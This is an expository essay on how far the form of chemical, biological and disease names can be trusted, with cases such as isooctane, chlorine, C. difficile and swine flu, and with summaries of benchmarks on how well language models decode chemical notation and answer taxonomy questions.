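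OPSIN parses a compound's name rather than looking it up in a database. It can therefore handle a new compound that no database contains, and it reports a failure when it cannot parse a name, according to the code for ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI systems. If it guessed instead, it would convert more names, but users could no longer treat its output as a deduction.

### Names that only look systematic

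Chemists also use thousands of older names, and some of these have parts that look as if they follow the rules. The prefix *iso-* traditionally marks a carbon chain with a single one-carbon branch on the carbon next to the end. Isobutane is 2-methylpropane, isopentane is 2-methylbutane and isohexane is 2-methylpentane. Isooctane would be 2-methylheptane by this pattern, but the name commonly means 2,2,4-trimethylpentane, which also has eight carbons, but in a chain of five with three branches.

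The fuel industry's isooctane defines 100 on the octane scale, which measures how well a fuel resists igniting too early in an engine. A reader who had learned *iso-* from three correct examples would take isooctane to be 2-methylheptane, which scores only about 22.

Some tins of toluene, sold as paint thinner, are still labelled *toluol*, although the compound has no hydroxyl group. The name is older than the rule that reserves *-ol* for compounds with such a group. Numbers in a name are a useful hint that it is systematic. The name 2,2,4-trimethylpentane gives the position of each branch, whereas the reader has to remember the structure of *isooctane*, the same compound. But the only safeguard is to know which system a name belongs to before decoding it.

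### Oxygen and muriatic acid

The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier coined the name *oxygen* from Greek words meaning "acid-former", because he believed that every acid contains oxygen. In 1787 he and three colleagues published a reformed system of chemical names that built on this theory.

Muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, was a problem for the theory that all acids contain oxygen, because nobody could extract oxygen from it. Lavoisier assumed that it consisted of oxygen and an undiscovered element. Chemists made a green gas from the acid and named it *oxymuriatic acid* because they thought it was the same acid with extra oxygen. In 1810 Humphry Davy reported that he could not get oxygen out of the gas even with white-hot charcoal, which should have combined with any oxygen present. He concluded that the gas was an element and that muriatic acid contained only this element and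 hydrogen.

Someone who inferred the composition of oxymuriatic acid from its name would have concluded, as Lavoisier's followers believed, that it contained oxygen. The substance is in fact the element chlorine. The name was consistent with the rest of the naming system, but Socrates had warned Cratylus that consistency among names does not make them correct.

Davy renamed the gas *chlorine*, after the Greek for its pale green colour. He pointed out that this name would imply no error even if the gas turned out to be a compound. The name *oxygen* survived and does no harm because chemists now treat it as an arbitrary label for the element with eight protons rather than as a description.

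### From structure to properties

Once readers have worked out the structure, they usually want to know what the substance does, such as whether it dissolves, burns, cures or kills. Naming rules don't cover this, so readers have to infer it from the measured properties of similar compounds. This is induction, and it can go badly wrong even when they have decoded the name perfectly. For instance, 2-methylpropan-2-ol melts at about 25 °C and can turn solid in a cool room, whereas 2-methylpropan-1-ol stays liquid down to about −108 °C.

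Methanol and ethanol molecules differ by one carbon and two hydrogens, and many predictions from one to the other are correct. Both burn and mix with water, and methanol boils at 65 °C and ethanol at 78 °C. But the body converts ethanol into acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, and methanol into formic acid, which damages the optic nerve. As little as 10 millilitres of methanol can blind a person. The same liver enzyme starts both conversions, so doctors can treat methanol poisoning with ethanol, which competes with methanol for the enzyme. The similarity of the molecules explains why the antidote works, but someone who inferred from it that methanol is safe to drink could die.

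The inference from methylmercury to ethylmercury erred towards caution. Methylmercury builds up in fish and poisoned thousands of people around Minamata in Japan. Ethylmercury comes from thiomersal, a preservative in some vaccines. In 1999 American health officials had no safety limit for ethylmercury, so they compared the amount in infant vaccines with the limits for methylmercury. Some infants could have exceeded one of those limits, so the officials asked manufacturers to remove the preservative. Later measurements showed that half of the ethylmercury in the blood is gone within about a week, compared with about a month and a half for methylmercury. Large studies also found no harm from the vaccines, although ethylmercury is poisonous in large doses. Using the methylmercury limits was reasonable before this evidence was available, but it would not be now.

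### Activity cliffs

Chemists who design drugs rely on the idea that similar molecules tend to have similar effects. An exception is the activity cliff, which *Advances in exploring activity cliffs* (Stumpfe, Hu and Bajorath, 2020) defines as a pair of structurally similar compounds that differ greatly in potency against the same target. The usual threshold is a tenfold or hundredfold difference, according to *Benchmarking compound activity prediction for real-world drug discovery applications*.

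*Exploring QSAR models for activity-cliff prediction* describes a much steeper cliff. Adding one hydroxyl group to a compound that blocks factor Xa, a protein that helps blood to clot, made the compound almost a thousand times as potent. The systematic name might change only by an extra *hydroxy* and a number. The added group can alter the molecule's shape or make it attach to a different part of the protein.

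Machine learning has not solved the problem. Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, tested 24 methods on data for 30 biological targets, and all of them struggled with activity cliff compounds. Other researchers have reported high accuracy, but *Accurate prediction of activity cliff compounds based on bioactivity profiles* (2026) describes the accuracy of predictions from structure as "low or moderate at best" when no information leaks from the training data into the test data.

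These results don't show that reasoning from structure usually fails. Researchers select cliffs because they are exceptions, and drug designers would have abandoned the similarity rule if it didn't work most of the time. But the structure alone rarely shows which pairs are exceptions, so someone has to test the compound.

### Chloroquine from a fish tank

In March 2020 an Arizona couple in their sixties swallowed chloroquine phosphate to protect themselves from COVID-19. The man died, and his wife needed intensive care. She told NBC News that she had the powder at home to treat her koi. She had recognised the name from television, where President Trump and others had been praising chloroquine as a possible treatment.

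She was right about the substance. Chloroquine phosphate for aquariums is the same compound as the active ingredient in chloroquine malaria tablets, and a chemist could have confirmed this from the name. But the couple reportedly took about a teaspoon each, which is several grams of powder. A malaria patient normally starts with one gram, and around five grams often kills an adult who does not get prompt treatment. The couple could not have learned from the name how much was safe to take, or whether the drug worked against COVID-19. In later large trials, its close relative hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients.

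Calling this a failure to understand the word would be odd, because a reader who knew the full systematic name and could draw the whole molecule would have been no safer without knowing the dose.

### How well language models decode names

Language models have to take the same two steps as people, and several recent tests help to separate those steps. Most of the tests compare IUPAC names with SMILES, a notation that writes out a molecule atom by atom. In SMILES, 2-methylpropan-2-ol is CC(C)(C)O, where the brackets mark branches and the reader fills in the hydrogens.

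Until recently, general-purpose models could hardly convert between SMILES strings and systematic names. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) gave models SMILES strings and asked for names. Models that reason at length before answering correctly named 29% to 44% of the molecules, while most earlier models had scored near zero. The researchers accepted any name that OPSIN converted back into the right molecule, which is fairer than requiring one official name. In the opposite direction, *Chem-R* (2025) reports that GPT-4o produced the right SMILES string for 2% of names and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 33%, compared with 70% for STOUT, a specialist program.

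Such a score mixes two skills, because a model may interpret the name correctly and then make a mistake in writing the SMILES. *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026) separated these skills by also letting models answer with a plain list of atoms and bonds. The study used 9,201 molecules from database entries newer than the models, so that the models were less likely to have memorised them. GPT-5 converted 43.7% of the names correctly into SMILES but 71.0% into the list. It had evidently interpreted many names correctly that a SMILES-only test would have counted as failures.

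The names were still harder to read than SMILES, which GPT-5 converted into the list 92.3% of the time. In another task, GPT-5 correctly counted the bonds on the shortest path between two atoms for 82.7% of the molecules when given names, 92.2% with SMILES and 98.5% with the list. Fused rings caused most of the trouble with names, as they once did for OPSIN. GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting and without tools, so these figures understate what it can do. A model that can call OPSIN has little need to decode a long name itself.

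Training on a few molecules does not necessarily teach a model the rules of chemical notation. In *MolReps*, Deng and Morris (2026) trained a small model on 200 molecules to convert between notations, including from IUPAC names. Its accuracy on new conversions of the same molecules rose from 4% to 75%. On 20 unseen molecules, accuracy stayed between 3% and 4%, although the share of answers in valid notation rose from 20% to 58%. The model had learned to write plausible strings and recognise particular molecules, but not to work out the notation for a new molecule. Without the test on unseen molecules, the researchers could easily have mistaken memory for deduction. A larger model trained on more examples might do better.

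### What a gap between notations shows

Two complete notations for a molecule describe the same structure, so a chemist with enough time could draw the same conclusions from either. If a model does much better with one than the other, it is not simply working out the structure and reasoning from that, though the gap alone does not show what it is doing instead.

Sometimes one notation includes the answer. Nam, Sun and Jung (2026), in *Molecular Strings for LLM Reasoning*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna about the handedness of molecules, the property that distinguishes mirror-image forms. The model was right more than 90% of the time with IUPAC names, which include the label *R* or *S*, and less than half the time with SMILES, where the reader must infer handedness from the order of the atoms. People would also find the IUPAC names easier.

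Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, found that no notation was best for every task. All 16 models did best with IUPAC names when matching molecules to English descriptions, probably because the descriptions use the same word parts. But with IUPAC names, many models did no better than chance at recognising two forms of a molecule that differ by a hydrogen ion. The researchers attribute this to IUPAC names being neutral by definition. That can't be the whole explanation, since IUPAC rules give *ethanoic acid* and its charged form, *ethanoate*, different names.

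Names can also help with the inductive step. Baker, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Molecular String Representation Preferences in Pretrained LLMs*, tested four older models on predicting which molecules pass from the blood into the brain. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, every model scored five to eight points higher with IUPAC names than with SMILES. Whether a drug will prove toxic in clinical trials is very hard to predict from structure, and on that question all four models scored close to 50 with either notation.

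In other cases the gap comes from memory. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, tested seven models on 896 approved drugs, giving each drug by its common name, its IUPAC name or its SMILES string. The largest model, Qwen2-72B, gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Question | Common name | IUPAC name | SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|
| What condition does the drug treat? | 43.5 | 9.5 | 0.9 |
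| Does it contain a benzene ring? | 71.0 | 88.6 | 84.3 |
| How many nitrogen atoms does it contain? | 40.0 | 51.8 | 61.6 |

Accuracy was higher with the systematic notations on the second and third questions, whose answers anyone can work out from the structure. The first question depends on facts that people mostly record with a drug's common name. When the researchers added the common name to the SMILES string, the model's accuracy on that question rose from about 1% to 42.5%, so it had the knowledge but could not retrieve it from the structure. Some of the correct answers may also have come from stems in the common names, such as -olol, since a model that recognises a beta blocker can guess that the drug treats high blood pressure.

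*ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in ten models, most of them newer. Given a compound's common name, the models produced the right IUPAC name 44.5% to 78.8% of the time and the right SMILES string 29.4% to 56.6% of the time. But the reasoning models correctly answered about 90% of simple, single-step questions about properties, though the test had only 50 of these. The pattern suggests that models often recall what a substance does without being able to write its structure.

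A low rate of agreement between notations is harder to interpret. In *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations*, Yan, Chen and Cho (2025) asked models to predict the products of 300 chemical reactions, once from SMILES and once from IUPAC names. The two answers matched at most 1% more often than chance. They suggest that models rely on surface patterns rather than chemistry. But only identical answers counted as a match, and the models, older ones such as GPT-4 and o3-mini, got many of the reactions wrong. A model that read both notations correctly but made a different mistake each time would still count as inconsistent.

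Saadi and Wang gave models the SMILES string of one drug together with the common name of another. When asked what the drug treats, Qwen2-72B answered correctly for the named drug 43.2% of the time, almost as often as when it was given the name alone. When asked about a benzene ring, it answered correctly for the drug in the SMILES string 83.9% of the time. It used whichever label was more useful for each question, and so described two different drugs as if they were one. When asked directly whether a name and a structure belonged together, the models rejected only 17.5% to 43.1% of the wrong names that came from similar molecules.

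## Scientific names of organisms

The scientific name of a species has two words, and a reader can rely on the first far more than the second. *Verbascum chaixii* is a European plant with tall spikes of yellow flowers. The first word, *Verbascum*, is its genus, the group of closely related species that English speakers call mulleins. The second word, the *epithet*, separates it from other mulleins. *Chaixii* honours the French botanist Dominique Chaix, so it gives no information about the plant. Botanists place the mulleins in a larger group, Scrophulariaceae, and the ending *-aceae* shows that this group is a family.

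### What the rules fix

Botanists and zoologists have separate naming rules. The rules for plants, algae and fungi are in the International Association for Plant Taxonomy (IAPT)'s *International Code of Nomenclature for algae, fungi, and plants* (2025). Zoologists follow the code of the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN).

A botanist who names a species must put the genus name first and add a single epithet. You can therefore tell that *Verbascum chaixii* belongs to the genus *Verbascum* even if you have never heard of the plant, much as you can tell the position of a hydroxyl group from *2-ol*.

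The position of the genus word matters, not its parts, because botanists may take a genus name from any source or invent one. *Ifloga*, for instance, is an anagram of *Filago*, another genus. The code normally bars botanists from reusing another genus's name, but this applies only within each code. *Oenanthe* is both a genus of small songbirds, the wheatears, and a genus of plants that includes the deadly hemlock water dropwort.

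Epithets are much less distinctive, because species in different genera can share one. In *Name game conundrum*, Ghafouri Moghaddam, Arias-Penna and colleagues (2023) found 153 epithets shared among 340 species in 52 genera of a single subfamily of parasitic wasps.

For groups larger than a genus, the ending of the name often marks the rank, but the two codes use some of the same endings differently:

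| Rank | Animals | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| Subclass | no fixed ending | -idae |
| Family | -idae | -aceae |
| Subfamily | -inae | -oideae |
| Tribe | -ini | -eae |
| Subtribe | -ina | -inae |

Someone who knows that *Felidae* is the cat family might assume that *Malvidae* is also a family, but it is a subclass of flowering plants. Endings can also match by coincidence. The second word in the name of the kingfisher *Tanysiptera carolinae* ends in *-inae* only because it is a Latin epithet formed from a woman's name. The lowercase *c* shows that it is not a subfamily name.

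Both codes provide for correcting wrong endings in family names. In 1844 a botanist published *Coscinodisceae* without the required ending, and botanists now correct it to *Coscinodiscaceae* but still credit him with the name. ICZN likewise requires zoologists to correct a wrong suffix. As a result, the predictive value of these endings is close to perfect once you know which code applies. Coverage is slightly lower for plants, because botanists may keep using eight old family names without *-aceae*, such as *Compositae* for the daisies and *Gramineae* for the grasses. Each has a regular alternative, here *Asteraceae* and *Poaceae*.

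### False names that stay in force

Botanists can also take an epithet from any source. Since January 2026, a new epithet must have 2 to 30 characters, but no rule requires it to be accurate.

Article 51.1 of the botanical code also forbids botanists to reject a name merely because it is inappropriate or "because it has lost its original meaning". Mill made the same point about Dartmouth. One of the code's examples is *Scilla peruviana*, a blue-flowered bulb from the western Mediterranean that does not grow in Peru. Linnaeus published the name in 1753, apparently following an earlier botanist who had been misinformed about where the bulbs came from.

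Taken literally, an epithet can fit a related species better than the one it names. *Petrosimonia oppositifolia* means "with opposite leaves", but only some of its leaves grow in opposite pairs. A close relative, *Petrosimonia brachiata*, has all its leaves in opposite pairs. A student who knew only Latin and had to match the two names to two specimens would probably get them the wrong way round.

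ICZN's *Article 18. Inappropriate and tautonymous names* sets the same rule for zoologists. Its examples include *Apus*, the genus of the swifts, which means "footless", although swifts have small feet. The best-known case is *Basilosaurus*, "king lizard", which the American naturalist Richard Harlan named in 1834 from some huge fossil bones that he thought came from a marine reptile. A few years later the anatomist Richard Owen examined the teeth and recognised the animal, an early whale, as a mammal. Owen proposed a new name, but zoologists kept Harlan's because it was older. The ending of the family name, *Basilosauridae*, correctly marks it as a family, but the rest wrongly suggests that its members are reptiles.

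The rule exists to keep names stable. If botanists renamed a plant whenever somebody found its name inaccurate, readers would struggle to connect older books and specimens with newer ones. Since January 2026 botanists have been able to reject newly published names that are derogatory to a group of people, but this exception doesn't cover names that are merely inaccurate.

### How often epithets are true

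Many epithets don't describe the organism. *Decoding the bare necessities of decapod crustacean nomenclature through the ages* sorts 22,363 names of crabs, shrimps and their relatives. About 43% refer to the animal's form, 24% to people and 19% to places. *Naming the menagerie* compares published counts for aloes, parasitic worms, spiders and plant-eating arthropods. Names based on form are the most common kind in three of these groups but a majority in none. Among aloes and spiders, names based on form have become much rarer since the late nineteenth century, while those based on people and places have increased.

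A descriptive epithet may still be little help. The two most common epithets among the crustaceans are forms of *intermedius* ("in between") and *affinis* ("related"), which are useless unless you know which other species the author had in mind. The name *Verbascum nigrum* contains the Latin for "black", but the plant's flowers are yellow. The word probably refers to a darker part of the plant, but a reader can't tell which part from the name. Epithets based on place names usually record where somebody found the species, which may be a small part of its range.

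Even sorting epithets by kind involves some guesswork. In *Historical, taxonomic, and cultural patterns in scientific naming across Animalia*, Nojiri, Inoshita and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini, a language model, to classify the epithets of animals from every major group. They checked a sample against the original descriptions where possible. The model chose the right one of four broad categories (form, place, person or other) in 86.7% of the cases they could evaluate. The model was itself inferring meaning from form, and it did fairly well because endings such as *-ensis* for places are good clues. But an epithet that refers to China or to long legs doesn't establish that the animal lives in China or has long legs.

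Lima, Passero and colleagues (2024), in *The Meaning of Plants' Names*, compared plants' names with their traditional uses and pharmacological effects. They searched two reference works on Brazilian useful and medicinal plants for names that suggest a particular medical or toxic effect, such as *Allamanda cathartica*, whose epithet means "laxative". They found 90 such species, most with a suggestive Latin name and some with a suggestive common name, and looked for studies of each. Of the 66 species with a recorded traditional use, 46 (70%) had one that matched the name. Of the 46 species with pharmacological data, 27 (59%) had a matching effect.

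These figures probably overstate how informative the names are. The plants came from books about useful plants, so most of them already had a reputation. Botanists also often took the name from the traditional use. *Heteropterys aphrodisiaca*, for example, has a reputation in Brazil as an aphrodisiac, so the agreement between its name and its use doesn't show that it works. And the researchers counted a match whenever the name and the use fell into the same one of 17 broad categories. *Eugenia dysenterica* matched because its name suggests dysentery and the laboratory studies concerned constipation and irritable bowel syndrome, all of which are gut problems.

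The study also lacks a comparison group. Stomach and nerve complaints were among the most common categories for these plants overall, so some plants with neutral names would match a randomly assigned meaning by chance. Without knowing how many, we can't say how much more likely a plant is to be a laxative if it has a name such as *cathartica*.

Lima and colleagues set aside 112 other species because their names suggest medicinal use without specifying an effect. Many have the epithet *officinalis*, as in *Salvia officinalis* (sage), which means that pharmacies used to sell the plant. It is reasonable to infer from the name that European apothecaries once stocked sage, but the name doesn't establish whether sage cures anything.

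### What a genus predicts

The genus is a better guide to an organism's traits than the epithet because it reflects a taxonomist's conclusion about which organisms belong together. The naming codes don't determine which species go into which genus. ICZN's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes nomenclature, the rules for forming and using names, from taxonomy, the science of grouping organisms using evidence such as their anatomy, genes and behaviour.

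Modern taxonomists try to make each genus a single branch of the tree of life, so that its members share a more recent ancestor with one another than with outsiders. Species inherit many traits from that ancestor, so if you know a few mulleins, you can predict a lot about the flowers and seed capsules of one you have never seen. Predictions are weaker for traits that evolve quickly or that arose in only one part of the genus.

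The genus name *Amanita* is good evidence of a mushroom's structure, but not of whether it is safe to eat. The death cap, *Amanita phalloides*, causes most of the world's deaths from mushroom poisoning, while Caesar's mushroom, *Amanita caesarea*, has been a delicacy since Roman times. Both have white spores and grow out of a sac at the base of the stem, as is typical of the genus. But the death cap's lethal toxins occur in only one section of the genus, and Caesar's mushroom belongs to a different one.

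A narrower group gives a better prediction, just as *-piprazole* is a better guide to a drug than *-prazole*. The code lets authors put the name of the section, a subdivision of the genus, in brackets between the genus and the epithet, but few people outside the field see it. Whether a forager should rely on the genus alone depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It is sensible to leave a mushroom alone because it is an *Amanita*, even though many species are harmless, but assuming one is safe because you ate another *Amanita* last year could be fatal.

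Bacteria can also acquire traits from one another. *Bacillus anthracis* causes anthrax, and farmers spray its close relative *Bacillus thuringiensis* on crops to kill caterpillars. In both species, the genes for the main toxins are largely on plasmids, small loops of DNA that can pass between cells. Two bacteria can therefore be nearly identical in the rest of their genes but differ in whether they make people sick.

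### When a species changes genus

*Clostridium difficile* causes severe diarrhoea, often in hospital patients who have taken antibiotics. For decades microbiologists kept it in the same genus as the bacteria that cause tetanus and botulism, because they are all rod-shaped, form tough spores and grow without oxygen. Gene sequences later showed that it is only distantly related to the core members of *Clostridium*. In 2016 microbiologists moved it to a new genus, and it became *Clostridioides difficile*. They chose a similar name so that doctors could keep writing *C. difficile* and saying "C. diff".

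Anyone who reasons from the old name will think the bacterium is more closely related to the one that causes tetanus than it is. They may also think the two names refer to different bacteria, or search for only one name and miss part of the research. But they will be right that it forms spores and grows without oxygen, because microbiologists used those traits to define the old genus.

The spores matter in hospitals because alcohol hand gel does not kill them, so staff have to wash their hands with soap and water. Someone who knew the new name might reason that the bacterium is no longer a *Clostridium* and so probably doesn't form spores. That mistake would be more dangerous than the one made by the person with the outdated name. The epithet *difficile* can also be misread. Microbiologists chose it because the bacterium was difficult to grow in the laboratory, not because it is difficult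 to treat, although it often is.

When taxonomists decide that a species belongs in a different genus, they change the genus word in its name. WHO does not make similar changes to drug names, so iniparib kept its misleading stem. Renaming a species keeps the genus word closer to current knowledge, but readers then have to deal with more than one name for the same organism.

Botanists mark such changes in the full form of a name, which includes abbreviations for the people who published it. In *Petrosimonia oppositifolia* (Pall.) Litv., the brackets show that Pallas first published the epithet in a different combination and that Litvinov later made the present one. Pallas had placed the plant in the genus *Polycnemum*, but a reader who doesn't know this can still tell from the brackets that an older name exists.

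Biologists deliberately keep some genus names that don't match the evidence. Genetically, the *Shigella* bacteria that cause dysentery belong within the species *Escherichia coli*. Microbiologists have kept the separate name because doctors are used to it and a change could cause confusion.

### A test with the answers in the names

The rule that a species name must include the genus had an odd effect on a test of language models. In *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?*, Sun, Xin and colleagues (2024) tested whether models knew enough to replace hand-built classification schemes. Their benchmark, TaxoGlimpse, covers ten schemes, ranging from eBay's shopping categories to the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) catalogue of more than two million organisms. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, which are far weaker than current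 models.

The questions went through each scheme one level at a time. The scheme for organisms had seven levels, from kingdoms and similar large groups down to species. A typical question asked whether one group is a type of another, and the model could answer yes, no or "I don't know". About half of the questions named the correct parent group. In the hard version, the rest named a close alternative, such as a different family from the same order.

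In most of the schemes, accuracy fell as the questions became more specific. At the middle levels of the NCBI catalogue, which concern orders, families and genera, most models did only slightly better than guessing. Accuracy then suddenly rose at the last level, where the questions asked which genus a species belongs to. The researchers had expected the opposite, because species are the most obscure entries in the catalogue. When they looked at the data, they noticed that the names of species and genera resemble each other, so a model can answer whether *Verbascum chaixii* is a type of *Verbascum* just by comparing the words.

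The researchers offered this as a likely explanation and did not test it by changing the names, but other evidence supports it. In another experiment, they asked about the same species at every level, from its genus up to its kingdom. Accuracy again fell as the levels became more specific in most schemes, but not in the NCBI catalogue. A scheme for the side effects of medical treatments, in which the names of neighbouring levels also overlap, was an exception in both experiments.

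The naming rules also explain why the clue is much weaker for inferring a family from a genus. Botanists and zoologists form the name of a family from the name of one of its genera, as *Rosaceae* comes from *Rosa*, so only that genus has a name that points to the family. The NCBI catalogue, as the researchers used it, had 107,615 genera in 10,215 families, so the clue is available for at most about one genus in ten. It is not available for *Verbascum*, whose family, *Scrophulariaceae*, is named after *Scrophularia*.

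The low scores at the middle levels also need careful reading, because Sun and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a failure to answer correctly. Across the hard NCBI questions, GPT-4 was right 65.3% of the time and answered "I don't know" 13.2% of the time. Claude 3 Opus was right 44.9% of the time but answered "I don't know" 45.6% of the time. Of the questions they did answer, GPT-4 got about 75% right and Claude about 83%. A score near 50% can therefore come from a model that guesses or from one that answers some questions correctly and abstains on others.

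### Bad reasoning or a bad question?

The models could answer the species questions from the names alone, without knowing anything about mulleins. This is sound reasoning, and a botanist would do the same, because the rules guarantee that the first word of a correct species name is its genus. It would be poor reasoning for a model to conclude from *Scilla peruviana* that the plant grows in Peru, because no rule requires the epithet to be accurate.

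The mistake is using the question to measure knowledge of organisms. A short program could get nearly every answer right by checking whether the genus in the question matches the first word of the species name. A system with no information about plants is therefore almost as likely to answer correctly as one with a lot.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model that knows the plant answers the species question correctly 99% of the time, and a model that only compares words does so 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 99 divided by 98, or about 1.01. Ten correct answers, if independent, would raise the odds that the model knows its plants by only about 11%. Now suppose that on questions about families, a model that knows the plants is right 95% of the time and one that doesn't is right 50% of the time. The ratio is 1.9, and ten correct answers would multiply the odds by about 600.

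Wrong answers to the species questions are more informative. A model that answers that *Verbascum chaixii* is not a *Verbascum* either hasn't learned how scientific names work or fails to apply what it has learned.

The questions are defensible if the study's purpose is to test whether a model can replace a company's database. The company needs the right genus, however the model finds it, and for up-to-date names, comparing words works as well as a lookup. But people also search with outdated names and common names. A model that only compares words would answer that *Clostridium difficile* does not belong to *Clostridioides*, and it could not get from the word "foxglove" to the plant's genus, *Digitalis*. An evaluator who wants to know what a model has learned about organisms could ask questions like these and score the others separately.

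Combining species questions with other questions distorts the overall score. Species questions made up 770 of the 3,696 hard questions on the NCBI catalogue, about a fifth. If GPT-4 got 95% of them right, then its overall score of 65.3% would mean it got only about 57% of the rest right.

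## Disease names that misled governments and the public

A new disease often has a popular name before any official body has considered one, whereas WHO approves a generic drug name before most patients hear of the drug. WHO (2015) notes that people outside science often coin these disease names, and that the names are hard to change once they have spread online. In April 2009, Mexico and the United States reported cases of a new influenza virus that soon became known worldwide as *swine flu*, a name that was accurate but still badly misled people.

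### Egypt's pigs

Egypt ordered the slaughter of all its pigs on 29 April 2009, when it had no swine flu cases in people or animals, according to VOA News' *Egypt Orders Immediate Mass Slaughter of Pigs* (2009). Joseph Domenech, chief veterinary officer of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, immediately objected that people were catching the disease from each other. The United Nations called the cull "a real mistake", according to RNZ's *Egypt orders cull of pig herds* (2009).

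Nobody seems to know how many pigs Egypt had before the cull. News reports usually gave 300,000, and some gave 400,000. But IRIN's *Egypt* (2009) quotes an official count from 11 May of 26,000 pigs killed and 131,652 remaining, or about 158,000 in total.

Two days before Egypt's order, the World Organisation for Animal Health, then known as the OIE, had objected to the name "swine influenza" because nobody had found the virus in an animal (OIE's *North-American Influenza* (2009)). On 30 April the OIE, FAO and WHO agreed to say "influenza A/H1N1" instead (CIDRAP's *Global agencies want 'swine' out of virus's name* (2009)). Two days later they and the World Trade Organization declared that hygienically handled pork was not a source of infection and that trade restrictions were unjustified (WOAH's *Joint WTO/OIE/WHO/FAO statement on A/H1N1 influenza* (2009)).

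That same day, 2 May, news came that the virus had been found in pigs in Canada. They had apparently caught it from a person, the reverse of what the name led people to expect.

The Egyptian government went ahead with the cull anyway. *Belatedly, Egypt Spots Flaws in Wiping Out Pigs* (Slackman, 2009) reports that the government changed its reason in May, after health officials abroad said that pigs were not passing on the virus. It now said the cull was meant to clean up the crowded neighbourhood of the *zabaleen*, the Christian rubbish collectors who kept pigs in Cairo. By September Egypt had more than 800 confirmed human cases and two deaths, and the food waste that the pigs used to eat was rotting in the streets. The cull had destroyed the livelihood of about 70,000 families, according to Bloomberg's *Egypt* (2009). The authorities did not allow pig slaughter at Cairo's El-Basatin abattoir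 again until April 2014.

The name "swine flu" can't fully explain Egypt's pig cull, because other governments heard it too. *Is it a policy crisis or it is a health crisis?* describes Egypt as the only country to order a mass slaughter of pigs, and compares the order with the killing of 25 million Egyptian birds within weeks during the 2006 bird flu outbreak. Bird flu had killed 26 people in Egypt, so officials had reason to be nervous about farm animals in a crowded city. Ibrahim (2009) sees the cull as part of a broader plan that harmed poor Copts (Egypt's main Christian community) and Muslims alike. If the government already wanted the pigs gone for other reasons, the name would have given it a convenient justification.

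### A true name and the wrong question

Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, said on 26 April that in terms of their virology, "they are swine influenza viruses". He was right. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had found genes from North American and Eurasian pig viruses, along with some from bird and human strains, and most of the bird and human genes had entered pig viruses years earlier. Geneticists later traced the pandemic virus to pigs in Mexico. The OIE had objected that nobody had found the virus in an animal, but nobody had yet tested the right herd.

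The mistake was to infer how people were catching the virus from a fact about its ancestors. Someone in New York that spring needed to keep away from people with a cough, and would have gained nothing by avoiding pigs. Form-based inference can fail this way in general, when a reader uses an accurate name to settle a question it does not answer. The couple who swallowed chloroquine made the same kind of mistake when they inferred from a correct chemical name that a fish-tank powder was safe.

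Inferring from the name *swine flu* that people caught the disease from pigs was an easy mistake, because the same inference had worked for bird flu. The H5N1 virus spread among birds, and people occasionally caught it from them, so killing infected flocks made sense. The two names have the same form, but people caught bird flu from birds and swine flu from one another. Readers have to guess how the two nouns in an English compound are related.

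On 30 April, the day the three agencies dropped "swine", the CDC gave the virus a more explicit official name, "swine-origin influenza A", according to *2009 H1N1 Flu ("Swine Flu") Terminology* (Savage, 2009). Virologists name individual samples by flu type, place, serial number, year and subtype, as in *A/California/04/2009(H1N1)*, and include an animal only if the sample came from one. This sample came from a person, so its formal name does not include "swine", even though the virus has pig ancestry.

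The name *H1N1* could mislead people in a different way, because another H1N1 strain already circulated every winter and the ordinary flu vaccine contained it. A reader could easily have concluded that last year's jab protected them from the new virus, which it didn't. The risk communication consultants Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard both opposed the change of name in *What's in a name: H1N1 versus swine flu* (2009), but Sandman thought this confusion was serious, while Lanard thought people would cope. The problem soon disappeared because the new virus displaced the old one.

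### What the name cost pig farmers

Several countries, including Ukraine, Indonesia and Thailand, banned American pork, and China and Russia banned it from states with confirmed cases. Peoria Magazine reports that the price of lean hog futures, contracts to buy pigs at a later date, fell by 12% within days. Hong Kong's Centre for Food Safety wrote in *Human Swine Influenza (Influenza A/H1N1) and Consumption of Pork* (2009) that some people feared catching the disease from pork because the name suggested a link with pigs.

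*The Effect of H1N1 (Swine Flu) Media Coverage on Agricultural Commodity Markets* (Attavanich, McCarl and Bessler, 2011) gives the best estimate of the damage. It links media coverage associated with the name "swine flu" to a loss of about $200 million, or 2.5% of revenue, in the American hog market between April and December 2009. The effect lasted about four months, and the prices of cattle, corn and soybeans hardly moved.

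The loss was real, but it is unclear how much of it the name caused. Newspapers would have mentioned pigs whatever the virus was called, because its origin was news. The slump also continued after the official name changed on 30 April, though this may be because journalists kept saying "swine flu". To isolate the effect of the word, researchers would need to compare people who read the same news with different names for the virus.

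### Spanish flu and monkeypox

The 1918 pandemic almost certainly didn't start in Spain, although the name *Spanish flu* suggests it did. The earliest known cases were in the United States, and historians still argue about where the virus came from. The name largely reflects where newspapers reported the epidemic openly, since Spain was neutral in the First World War and the countries at war censored their press.

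A country that reports an outbreak promptly may get a disease named after it, which gives the next country a reason to keep quiet. *Improving Influenza Nomenclature Based on Transmission Dynamics* calls this the "Spanish flu" effect. The OIE overlooked this effect in 2009 when it proposed replacing "swine influenza" with "North-American influenza" and cited Spanish influenza as a precedent.

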